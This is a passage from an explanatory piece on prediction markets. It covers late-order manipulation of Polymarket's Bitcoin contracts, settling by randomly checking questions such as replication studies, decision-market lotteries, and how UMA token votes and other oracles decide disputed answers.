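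Dai and colleagues looked for likely manipulation in the tenth of periods with the largest late orders relative to the period's normal trading. When one side was trading at 90 cents or more ten seconds before the end and the late orders went against it, that side lost 34% of the time. In normal periods, such favourites lost 1% of the time.

The blockchain records every trade, so the researchers could also work out who gained. They labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the selected periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall:

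| Type of account | Profit in 1,613 periods with large late orders | Profit in the other 14,460 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| 227 market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| About 242,000 others | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These totals are less conclusive than they look. Sorting accounts by their profit in certain periods will produce a group that did well in those periods, and some of its members may just have been lucky. Removing the winners also makes the remaining accounts look worse.

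The timing and direction of the Bitcoin orders are better evidence. The main innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging, buying Bitcoin to offset the risk on contracts they had sold. Dai and colleagues argue that market makers would have had almost nothing to hedge once one side was trading above 90 cents, yet late orders often changed which side won those contracts. The market makers' exposure also built up throughout the five minutes, while the Bitcoin orders came in a burst at the end.

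Manipulation can hurt people who never trade with the manipulator. In one model, Bitcoin dealers can't tell a manipulator's late buying from ordinary buying, so they raise their prices less in response to either. An honest late buyer is then less likely to turn a losing contract into a winning one. In the model's numerical example, an ordinary trader pays 50 cents for a contract that has only a 47% chance of paying out.

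Dai and colleagues propose either using a longer period or settling on an average price. Over a longer period, the price has more time to move well away from its starting point, so a last-second push is less likely to change the outcome. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the late surge was only about 7%, and they found no reversal afterwards.

With a 60-second average, moving the settlement price by $10 requires moving Bitcoin's price by $60 for ten seconds or by $10 for the full minute. Polymarket announced a switch to averaging in July 2026, a month after the paper was first posted, and has used a 60-second average for the five-minute contract since 14 August.

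The pattern largely disappeared after the switch. In the 79 days before it, large late orders against a favourite trading at 90 cents or more had overturned the favourite 27% of the time. In the 79 days from 14 August, the figure was 2.5%, close to the 2.0% in normal periods. The 921 accounts that met the definition of a manipulator before the switch had made $7.4 million in periods with large late orders, and afterwards they made $8,000. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked them for doing well, but luck can't explain why large late orders so rarely overturned favourites after the switch. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that traders had started spreading their attempts to move the price over the whole minute.

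Averaging gives less protection when a change in the proxy lasts. A school that coaches its pupils all year will raise the average of twelve monthly tests as easily as the result of one. For such a proxy, the exchange could limit each trader to fewer than C ÷ d contracts, but it would have to know which accounts belong to the same trader. Dai and colleagues counted 243,155 accounts in the Bitcoin market and could not tell how many belonged to the same people.

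## Checking a random sample of questions

If finding the true answers is expensive but possible, the sponsor can check a random sample of questions instead of using a proxy. She lets people trade on every question, picks a few at random after trading closes, pays to find their answers, and settles only those contracts. Traders can't tell in advance which questions she will pick, so they have a reason to forecast all of them carefully.

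### Why the average payment stays the same

Let p be the chance that the sponsor checks a question, and let X be what a trader would win or lose on it if the sponsor checked everything. The sponsor pays X ÷ p if she checks the question and nothing if she doesn't, so

expected pay = p × (average of X ÷ p) + (1 − p) × 0

= average of X

Any forecast therefore earns the same on average as it would in an ordinary market, and the honest forecast still earns the most.

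The proof assumes that whether a question is checked is independent of its answer. If the sponsor instead checks the claims that look doubtful to her, traders will forecast how often doubtful-looking claims turn out to be true, and their prices will be too low for the other claims.

When every question has the same chance p of being checked, traders have reason to forecast honestly even if their payouts aren't divided by p. Without the division, a trader's expected gains and losses all shrink in the same proportion, so her best forecast doesn't change. But if the sponsor checks 5% of the questions, she earns a twentieth as much on average, so she has less reason to do research.

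Dividing by p matters more when some questions are more likely to be checked than others. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) warn in *Replication Markets* that traders who can guess which questions the sponsor will check may concentrate on those, because their other bets probably won't pay. Suppose the sponsor checks 20% of cheap online experiments and 1% of expensive field studies. Without adjustment, a good forecast about an online experiment earns 20 times as much on average as one about a field study. Dividing by p multiplies the payoffs by 5 for online experiments and 100 for field studies, so the two forecasts earn the same on average.

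### A thousand questions and fifty checks

Suppose a sponsor has 1,000 questions, and each costs $5,000 to check. Checking 50 of them costs $250,000 instead of $5 million. A trader has a signal about each question that is right 70% of the time, and the market uses the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100. In an ordinary market, she would win $33.6 or lose $51.1 on each question, for an average profit of about $8.2. With 5% of questions checked and payoffs 20 times as large, she has a 3.5% chance of winning $673, a 1.5% chance of losing $1,022 and a 95% chance of getting her stake back, so her average profit is still about $8.2.

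Across all 1,000 questions, the trader expects to make about $8,200 under either arrangement. If the sponsor checks every question, her total will fall within about $1,200 of that figure two times in three. If the sponsor checks only 50, that margin grows to about $5,500, and she has an 8% chance of losing money overall despite having good information. With 50 checked, someone who forecasts only ten questions has a 60% chance that none of them will count.

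The sponsor's largest possible total loss to traders stays at about $69,300. She can lose up to $1,386 on each question she checks, 20 times the usual $69.3, but she checks only a twentieth of the questions.

Traders may also run out of cash. An exchange that treats each question separately would ask this trader to deposit $1,022 on every one, or more than $1 million in total. But if the sponsor will check exactly 50 questions, the trader can't lose more than about $51,000, which is also the most she could lose if the sponsor checked all 1,000. The exchange can require only that amount as a deposit if it looks at all her bets together.

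Larger payoffs are a more stubborn problem for people who dislike risk. Take a trader who has $2,000, values each doubling of her wealth equally and bets on a single question. She believes 70%, and the forecast stands at 50%:

| Chance of a check | Payoffs multiplied by | Her loss if she moves the forecast to 70% and is wrong | Where she actually stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | $51 | 69% |
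| 10% | 10 | $511 | 64% |
| 5% | 20 | $1,022 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | $5,108 | 53% |

With a 1% chance of a check, the forecast barely moves, and the sponsor learns little of what the trader knows. If every question has the same chance of a check, the sponsor can use a smaller multiplier. When she checks 5% of questions, a multiplier of 5 would let this trader move the forecast to about 66%, but the trader would have a quarter of the reward for gathering information.

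The sponsor could also sell contracts at the usual price and pay $20 on each winning contract if she checks the question. The trader would then spend $51.1 to move the forecast to 70%, which is the most she could lose. Her average profit would again be $8.2. But she would lose her whole stake 96.5% of the time, usually because nobody checked the question, so few people would want to keep trading.

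### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial in which one person's time was scarce. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the Continent's did. Forecasters predicted how likely she would think each claim was after she had researched it for about 45 minutes. They gave a full distribution over her possible answers rather than a single number.

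Forecasters received a base payment plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast, with more weight on claims that mattered more to the book's argument. They didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would investigate. She spent six hours investigating eight of the ten, chosen at random.

The 19 forecasters the organisers recruited through forecasting circles did well. Their combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own guesses, made after three minutes on each claim, scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, also scored about −4, but they didn't know who would judge the claims, which made her verdicts harder to predict.

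The organisers estimated that, even without counting their own time, a forecast from the first group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well for much less money.

This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can predict a careful researcher's conclusions, but it is a weak test of random checking. Because eight in ten claims were selected, forecasters had little reason to worry that their work would go unrewarded. Van Nostrand also read a summary of the forecasters' sources and reasoning, with their opinions removed, before she reached her verdicts. A forecaster who posted persuasive evidence could therefore have moved a verdict towards their own forecast. Her verdicts are also a proxy for the truth. Her answers changed little when she later spent three more hours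 on each of two claims and reviewed her notes on the others, but this consistency doesn't show that she was right.

### Three thousand claims from social science

The largest application has been Replication Markets, part of SCORE, a programme announced in 2019 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. SCORE was meant to produce a credibility score for each of about 3,000 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, but its researchers had the resources to repeat only a few of the studies. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) put the share at about 5% in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, while Liu and colleagues expected about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with other existing data, or 8% in all.

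Forecasters assessed about 300 claims a month. They gave private estimates in a survey for a week, then traded for two weeks. A contract paid out if a repeat of the study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Traders used play money, but the organisers offered real prizes totalling more than $100,000, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019).

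A prize fund keeps the sponsor's total payout fixed. For example, in an opening round on replication rates across whole fields, the organisers set aside $4,320 to divide among traders in proportion to the points they earned. If every claim is equally likely to be checked, multiplying everybody's points by 20 doesn't change their shares of such a fund. But the shares still depend heavily on chance, because a good forecaster may have done her best work on claims that nobody tries to replicate.

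The replication results would also take a year or more. To keep people interested, the organisers paid monthly prizes for the survey, using a method that scores forecasters against one another without checking outcomes. Each claim still got little attention. In early 2020, about 150 active traders had hundreds of claims to consider in each round.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 large replications, which covered about 1% of the claims. Replication Markets classified 73% of them correctly. When one successful and one failed replication are picked at random, its forecasts rank the successful one higher about 76% of the time. A rival project, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before estimating its chance of replicating. It did equally well at ranking and classified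 68% correctly.

Earlier markets had also classified 73% of studies correctly, in a set of 104 that researchers repeated in full. So there is no sign that the low chance of a check made the forecasts worse. But 37 replications are too few to rule out that effect, since the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

It is also unclear how much of this accuracy came from the traders. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, explains in his notes on *Replication* that the organisers set each opening price with a simple rule based on the original study's p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could have produced the result. He says the rule had been 60–70% accurate in the past. Without any trading, the market might therefore have scored only a little lower.

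Forecasts of whether studies will replicate are imperfect even when traders expect researchers to repeat every study. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of markets in which participants received $50 each to trade on whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Students at the University of Hong Kong, joined in some cases by other early-career researchers, repeated all 28 experiments. The correlation between final prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Traders were too optimistic on average, predicting that 70% of the results would replicate when only 57% did.

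The markets put 18 of the 28 results (64%) on the right side of 50%. Someone who predicted success every time would have gotten 16 right. The correlation was 0.08 in the first set of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second set of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. They regard such forecasts as a complement to replications rather than a substitute.

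### Policies that nobody adopts

A sponsor with enough money can repeat any of these experiments, but she can't observe what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. The closest substitute is a conditional contract like those on the congestion charge, which the exchange cancels if the city doesn't adopt the charge.

Comparing the price of a contract that counts only if a city adopts a policy with the price of one that counts only if the city rejects it can make a helpful policy look harmful. For example, a health measure can seem to cause deaths if governments adopt it only when many people are already dying. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a national mask mandate during the Covid-19 pandemic.

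Suppose a mild wave and a severe wave of infection are equally likely, and everyone agrees on the following figures:

| | Mild wave | Severe wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 10% | 90% |

The mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in either wave. Always imposing it would reduce the average death toll from 300,000 to 240,000. But if the government imposes it, there is a 90% chance that the wave is severe, so traders will expect 368,000 deaths. If the government doesn't, they will expect 140,000. A reader who compares the two prices might conclude that the mandate kills 228,000 people.

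A lottery can separate the effect of the mandate from the severity of the wave. Suppose the government promises that, one time in ten, it will flip a coin to decide whether to impose the mandate. The exchange cancels every contract unless the decision is made by coin flip, and multiplies the payoffs by 20 because each contract has a 5% chance of counting. The coin is no more likely to land on "mandate" in a severe wave, so the prices will be 240,000 and 300,000, and the difference is the effect of the mandate. The other nine times in ten, the government can decide however it likes.

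### When the prices make the decision

In a decision market, the prices determine what the sponsor does. If she always adopts the option with the best price, a trader can profit by steering her towards the wrong one.

Suppose a city has two traffic schemes, A and B, and will adopt whichever has the higher chance of success according to market prices. The prices imply 75% for A and 20% for B. A trader knows that the right figures are 80% and 60%. If she corrects both prices, the city adopts A, and she earns almost nothing because A's price was nearly right. If she corrects B's price but pushes A's down to 59%, the city adopts B, and she makes a large profit because B's price was far too low. She loses nothing on her false forecast about A, since the exchange calls off all bets on A.

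Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder solved this problem in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). In their scheme, which Liu and colleagues proposed for choosing studies to replicate, the sponsor gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the payoffs on the chosen option by that chance. In the example, the city could adopt the higher-priced scheme with 95% probability and the other with 5%. With b at 100, the trader's prospects are:

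| | Corrects both prices | Pushes A down to 59% and corrects B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheme with the higher price | A | B |
| Expected profit if the city always adopts that scheme | $0.7 | $38.2 |
| Expected profit with the 5% lottery and adjusted payoffs | $38.9 | $28.9 |

With the lottery, the trader expects to be paid for her forecasts on both schemes, whichever has the higher price. Misstating A's chance of success now costs her $10. The lottery also makes the city adopt the worse scheme 5% of the time, which lowers its average chance of success from 80% to 79%. The false forecast would have lowered it to 60%.

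Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues ran such a market with real money in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether each of 41 published experiments would replicate. They promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17, picked at random. A winning share in one of the top or bottom 12 paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked, so a winning share in either of the two picked paid 8.5 tokens.

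Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, weaker than the 0.67 the researchers had assumed when planning the study. An unpaid survey of the same people beforehand did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48. Both randomly selected experiments failed to replicate, but two results are too few to show whether prices in the middle group were accurate.

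A share in an experiment from the middle group had an 88% chance of paying nothing, whether or not it was correct, while a correct share in one of the extreme groups was certain to pay. The average payouts were equal, but a cautious trader would prefer to bet on the extreme groups. She might even push a price up or down to make sure the researchers would repeat an experiment she had bet on.

### The objection that nobody will use a lottery

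Researchers can easily repeat two randomly chosen experiments, but a government would find it much harder to defend ordering a whole country to wear masks because of a coin toss, especially if it already believes it knows the better choice. Traders may also doubt that the government will follow the coin. If they expect it to ignore the coin when a mandate comes up in a mild wave, a mandate contract will again count mostly in severe waves, and the bias will return.

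A sponsor can reduce the harm from a bad draw by making the chance very small, but this increases the multiplier on payoffs. At a 1% chance, payoffs have to be 100 times as large, and a trader with $2,000 will move a forecast on a single question by only about three points. A chance small enough to make the lottery harmless to the sponsor would also make the bets unattractive to people who dislike risk.

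Lotteries are more practical when the sponsor makes many similar decisions. A foundation with a thousand grant applications could award 50 grants by lottery among the eligible applicants and use those results to settle its contracts. A city introducing a tutoring programme in stages could choose the order of schools at random. In both cases some applicants or schools have to miss out anyway, and traders can spread their bets over many draws, neither of which is true of a single national decision.

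The sponsor may not need a lottery to remove the bias if traders know everything she will use to decide. Suppose the government publishes its infection data and decides as soon as trading closes. If everybody can see by then that the wave is severe, the contracts will trade at 400,000 deaths with a mandate and 500,000 without one, and the difference is the mandate's effect in that wave. Publishing the data does not stop a trader from pushing down the price of one option so that the government chooses another. The bias also returns if officials withhold a forecast of hospital admissions, because traders would then treat the decision to impose a mandate as a sign that the forecast was bad.

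Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government imposes the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. They score the answers against those of another panel instead of using conditional contracts.

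## Letting judges or token holders vote on the answer

Somebody has to look at the evidence and announce the answer, whether a sponsor checks every question or a random few. Blockchain developers call the person, vote or program that does this an oracle. An exchange can leave the job to its own staff, appoint an outside judge or hold a vote. Polymarket can send disputed answers to a vote among people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. These voters earn money by voting with the majority, and many of them also bet on Polymarket.

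### Staff and named judges

Kalshi decides the outcome of its contracts itself. Rahman and colleagues point out that some bookmakers have resisted paying out, but a prediction market has no reason to, because it holds enough cash to pay whichever side wins. Kalshi's staff could still misread the evidence, bet secretly or favour a large customer. But traders know that Kalshi made the decision, and the company could lose its federal licence.

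An exchange can also appoint a judge with its own reputation, such as a news agency. The Associated Press has experimented with writing American election results onto a blockchain, where a market's software could read them automatically. If traders lost confidence in one agency, the exchange could switch to another.

A single judge can handle only so many questions. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, call this trusted centre a bottleneck that limits what people can bet on. Developers of blockchain markets wanted to let anyone list a question without having to trust one company, so many of them turned to votes.

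### How Polymarket settles a question

Suppose a contract on whether a parliament will pass a bill by Friday has a required deposit, or bond, of $750 and a two-hour challenge period.

1. Someone proposes the answer "yes" and deposits $750.
2. For two hours, anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by depositing a bond of the same size. If nobody does, "yes" becomes final, the proposer gets her bond back and the "yes" contracts pay out.
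3. A first challenge normally cancels the proposal and reopens the question, so one mistaken or malicious challenge can't force a vote.
4. If someone challenges the next proposal too, the question can go to UMA holders. They deposit tokens in order to vote, and each token counts as one vote. Their ballots stay secret until voting closes.
5. An answer needs 65% of the votes to win. Holders who voted for it earn a reward, and those who voted against it lose a small part of their deposit. Whichever of the proposer and the challenger was wrong forfeits the bond, and part of it goes to the other.

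Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's use of this process from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. The records contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Undisputed answers typically became official within ten minutes of the end of the challenge period. After a reset, a new proposal typically arrived within an hour. In 253 cases somebody also disputed a later proposal, and the oracle then typically took another three or four days to settle the question.

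Even if only 1% of answers are disputed, some of the other 99% may be wrong. Disputes are rare partly because most questions have an obvious answer, but a false proposal in a small market may also go unnoticed. A proposer who owns 10,000 "no" contracts risks a $750 bond to gain $10,000 from a false "no", so she profits on average if there is more than a 7% chance that nobody will challenge her. That chance is probably higher in an obscure market, which perhaps nobody is watching, than in a popular one, which traders on the other side have good reason to watch.

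On the newest version of the oracle in these records, between 99.8% and 99.9% of first proposals matched the final answer in September, October and November 2025. These rates are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because a proposal that nobody challenges automatically becomes the final answer. In November, one account made 45% of the proposals, and five accounts made 71%. Challenges came from a wider group, with 39 accounts raising that month's 64 disputes.

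The number of disputes has since grown. According to Outlook Money, Polymarket settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading through UMA's dispute process in April 2026, compared with 79 contracts six months earlier. The share of contracts that ended in dispute may not have risen, since Polymarket may also have listed more contracts overall.

### Augur's rising stakes

Augur, an early prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, requires a larger stake for each new challenge to an answer. Under the rules it published in 2018, if the first reporter stakes tokens worth $1,000 on "yes", challengers must stake $2,000 on "no" to overturn that answer. Supporters of "yes" can reverse it again with another $3,000, and the next challenges require $6,000, $12,000 and so on. After each challenge, the leading side has twice as much at stake as the other. If its answer stands, it takes the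 other side's stake, a 50% gain on its own.

The rising cost lets people with little money correct an early error, and it forces a dishonest group to risk more each time someone disputes its answer. If the latest stake reaches 2.5% of all Augur's tokens, the system splits into separate copies, one for each answer. Token holders must move their tokens to one copy and can't move them back. Traders should prefer the copy with the true answer, so tokens in the other copies should lose most of their value.

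UMA has no such split, so a majority that imposes a false answer keeps its tokens in the only version of UMA and loses money only if the token's price falls. Augur's threat to split is stronger, but carrying it out would disrupt every other market on the platform, and an opponent with enough money can delay traders' winnings for weeks. Freeman and colleagues also note that Augur's original designers gave no theoretical justification for the parameters they chose.

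### Paid to agree

UMA pays voters for matching one another, so it relies on voters expecting each other to choose the true answer. They almost certainly do when the question is about a football result, because everyone can look up the score.

A voter who isn't sure what the others will say has a harder choice. Suppose she gains $100 for voting with the majority and loses $100 for voting against it. She thinks a politician's outfit was a suit, but she puts a 60% chance on the majority voting that it wasn't. On average, she loses $20 if she votes for her own opinion and gains $20 if she votes against it.

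Such a vote can also waste what the voters know if they copy one another. If 11 voters each have an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and all vote honestly, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the vote will be unanimous but right only 70% of the time.

UMA's secret ballots make copying harder but don't prevent it. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders "thrashing it out in an online chatroom". A large holder can announce her position there before anyone votes, and small holders who expect her side to win do best by voting with her. Rahman and colleagues warn that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer early.

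Later sections describe payment rules that make blind agreement less profitable. But any reward for agreeing is weak protection against someone with a large bet on the answer.

### When a false vote pays

Suppose a token holder has deposited $2 million of tokens, and voting with the minority costs 0.1% of the deposit, or $2,000. The true answer is "yes", but she owns 500,000 "no" contracts, which will pay $500,000 if the vote result is "no". She gains by voting "no" if her vote raises the chance of that false result by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the false answer wins, she is in the majority, so she collects a reward and the honest voters pay the penalty.

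The value of her tokens is a bigger deterrent than the penalty. A scandal could drive users away from UMA and lower its price. A 10% fall would cost her $200,000, which still leaves her $300,000 ahead, and she breaks even only if the price falls by 25%. Leaving aside the small penalties and rewards, a holder profits from a false result if

payout on her bets > value of her tokens × fall in the token's price

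An attacker can profit from corrupting a token vote even when buying control of it costs more than she could gain, because she still owns the tokens afterwards. UMA's designers have argued that such a vote is safe, which overstates the protection. Suppose all the voting tokens are worth $30 million, and she buys 65% of them for $19.5 million. If her false result halves the token price, she loses $9.75 million, so she would profit from rigging the vote on any bet that pays more than that. By the designers' comparison, bets of up to $19.5 million would be safe. In practice, buying so many tokens would raise their price and add to her costs.

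A successful attack also makes the next one cheaper. Once the token's price has halved, the same 65% of tokens is worth $9.75 million, and another halving would cost the holder $4.9 million. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a possible spiral.

杨 explains in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that Polymarket keeps a contract open for trading while UMA holders decide the answer. A large holder can therefore decide how to vote and then buy the side that her vote makes more likely to win. Other traders have to guess how she and the other voters will vote. Outlook Money describes prices moving as traders tried to anticipate the vote in a dispute over whether the United States and Israel had struck Iranian facilities.

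### Paying judges who also trade

Freeman and colleagues worked out how to keep judges honest when some of them have bets. They assume that the exchange can verify that its judges, whom they call arbiters, are different people, but can't tell which trades are theirs. Their design has four parts:

- A "yes" contract pays the fraction of arbiters who vote yes. If seven out of ten do, it pays 70 cents.
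- The exchange preferably chooses the arbiters after trading closes, so that nobody can build up bets on a question she knows she will judge.
- Traders pay a fee when they open a position, and the exchange uses the fees to pay the arbiters.
- The exchange pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays her only if their votes match.

Fractional payouts limit what one person can gain by lying. In an all-or-nothing vote, a single ballot can sometimes change the value of every contract by a dollar. With ten arbiters and fractional payouts, one ballot changes it by 10 cents.

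The payment for matching votes depends on how surprising the answer is. Let c be a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how common "yes" votes are likely to be, and let k set the size of the payments. Then

- two matching "yes" votes earn each arbiter k × (1 − c)
- two matching "no" votes earn each arbiter k × c
- votes that differ earn nothing

To set c, the exchange needs to know what an arbiter would expect another arbiter to have seen, given their own evidence. In the running example, with a 50% prior and signals that are right 70% of the time, an arbiter who saw evidence for "yes" would put the chance that another also saw "yes" at 58%, while one who saw evidence for "no" would put it at 42%. The exchange sets c halfway between the two, at 50%. The difference between them, δ, is 0.16. For a basketball result, δ would be close to 1, since anyone who looked up the score would expect everyone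 else to have found the same one.

An arbiter who owns n contracts and is one of m arbiters does best to vote honestly, if the others do, as long as

k ≥ 2n ÷ (m × δ)

Suppose she is one of ten arbiters, owns 1,000 "yes" contracts and has seen evidence for "no". A false vote would raise the payout on her contracts by $100. The exchange therefore has to pay her at least $100 more, on average, for an honest vote:

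| Chance that two arbiters saw the same thing | δ | Smallest k that works | Average pay for an honest vote | Average pay for a false vote | Average cost of ten honest arbiters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | $200 | $100 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 65% | 0.30 | $667 | $217 | $117 | $2,167 |
| 58% | 0.16 | $1,250 | $363 | $263 | $3,625 |

The exchange has to pay arbiters more to keep them honest on unclear questions, because even an honest arbiter will often disagree with her partner. Appointing more arbiters doesn't help much. Each one has less influence on the payout, so the exchange can pay each one less, but the maximum total stays the same because there are more of them to pay.

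Freeman and colleagues then calculated whether trading fees could cover the payments. In the hardest case, an arbiter can keep returning to the market to buy whenever the price is at its lowest. The fee then has to satisfy

fee² ÷ (1 + fee) ≥ 2 × (largest share of the money at risk that belongs to one arbiter) ÷ δ

If the question is perfectly clear and no arbiter has put up more than 0.1% of the money, a fee of 4% to 5% is enough. If everyone trades only once, a fee of less than 5% can be enough even if an arbiter has put up 2% of the money. Freeman and colleagues conclude that realistic fees of about 5% should be enough in practice.

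This conclusion holds only if nobody has a very large bet. By the same formula, an arbiter with 10% of the money would require a fee of about 56% in the hardest case. Even with a 5% fee, nobody who wants to make money would buy "yes" above about 95 cents or sell it below about 5 cents, so the market can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance.

Fees also can't stop the arbiters from agreeing on a false answer. In the running example, they could all vote "yes" whatever they saw, and each would earn $625 instead of an average of $363. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it open. They guarantee only that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, which doesn't protect against a group that colludes or one person who holds several seats under different names.

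The fractional payout also makes the arbiters' votes a noisy proxy for the truth. If honest arbiters are right 70% of the time and the true chance of a yes is 90%, a contract pays 66 cents on average.

UMA's vote lacks most of these protections. A holder can have as many votes as she can buy, she knows in advance that she can vote, and her bets can pay a full dollar if the false answer wins. Rahman and colleagues found no deployed market that uses voting schemes with formal guarantees. They think this is partly because such schemes are complicated to run and vulnerable to people with multiple accounts.

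### Who has the votes

A few accounts dominate UMA's votes. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the top 13 had more than the 65% needed to pass an answer. Outlook Money reports that nine accounts accounted for about half of all the votes used to settle Polymarket questions over three years.

The Wall Street Journal examined individual disputes in 2026 and found that the ten largest accounts usually cast more than half the votes. According to The Defiant's summary, the Journal also found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

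These counts could understate the problem, because one person can have several accounts and investigators can find only some of the links between them. The counts also don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, since a person who believes the answer is yes has reason both to buy "yes" contracts and to vote "yes". And even if a voter had a bet on the outcome, her votes didn't necessarily decide the result. Comparing how the same people vote when they have bets and when they don't would be more informative.

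### Four disputes

Polymarket traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. UMA holders settled the contract as "yes" that March, though the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports at the time, one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket told users that the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

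A Polymarket contract asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. The dispute began in June, when he wore an outfit that the BBC, the *New York Post* and others called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. Holders of the UMA token settled the contract as "no" in July.

After the June 2026 memorandum, Polymarket settled the contracts on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran as "yes". NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports that traders who lost objected on two grounds. They said the memorandum seemed temporary because it committed the two countries to another 60 days of talks on a final agreement. They also objected that the official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline of one of the main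 contracts. That contract alone drew $66 million in trading, according to 杨.

The losing traders also analysed the vote, and one of them calculated that seven of the 565 voters had more than half of the votes. They found at least three accounts that had bet on "yes" and also voted "yes", which UMA's rules allow. The traders were preparing to go to court, so they had a strong motive to look for evidence against the voters. Even if their figures are right, the three accounts would matter only if they had a large share of the tokens.

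The fourth dispute concerned Strategy, which holds a large reserve of Bitcoin. Traders argued over an $85 million market on whether the company had sold any in May 2026, and Polymarket settled the contract as "no". Two investors have sued, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). They point out that Strategy disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing. If the filing is accurate, the remaining question is whether that sale met the contract's terms. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a new lawsuit alleges more broadly that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

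Polymarket's main defence is that an independent system, UMA, makes these decisions. Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The arrangement has some merit, because an exchange that overruled UMA whenever its customers complained would be acting as the judge itself, and traders would have to trust it as they trust Kalshi.

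But Polymarket has kept some technical means to intervene in disputes. Nechepurenko found that its software lets administrators pause a question, reset it or, after a waiting period, settle it by hand. Administrators seem to use these powers rarely. The records up to November 2025 cover more than 185,000 questions and contain 17 events in which administrators paused or flagged a question, plus ten other administrative events.

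### Bad wording and bad votes

Voters may honestly disagree about what a contract means, or they may give an answer they know to be false. Losing traders tend to allege dishonesty in both cases. Of the four disputes, the one over the minerals contract gives the strongest grounds for calling the result wrong, because Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification. Even voters with no money at stake could have disagreed about the suit and Iran contracts. The answer to the Strategy contract depends on how its exact terms apply to the sale.

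An exchange can reduce honest disagreement by writing better contracts and explaining them early. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by market creators, affecting 1,350 questions. Of these clarifications, 83% came after the exchange had opened the question with the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. That is early enough to guide voters but often too late for traders, who may have bought their contracts on a different reading. About 1% came after a first proposal and before either a challenge or the end of the challenge period, when a clarification could decide who got paid. If voters simply follow the clarification, the exchange's staff have in effect decided the answer.

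Another option is to pay each side 50 cents per contract when the wording gives no clear answer. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II*, Nechepurenko found 410 such payouts among 99,283 settled contracts. A split leaves everybody partly dissatisfied, but it can spare voters from inventing an answer. It also reduces the gain from dishonest voting. If the honest result is a split, a false "yes" adds only 50 cents to each "yes" contract a voter holds, instead of the dollar it would add if the honest result were "no".

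Dishonest voting needs different remedies. Rahman and colleagues recommend secret ballots, randomly chosen panels and larger panels on appeal, with higher bonds to discourage weak appeals. An exchange could also forbid people to vote on questions they have bet on, but it can't enforce that rule if voters are anonymous and can trade through another account. It would have to verify their identities and so give up much of the openness that attracted developers to voting.

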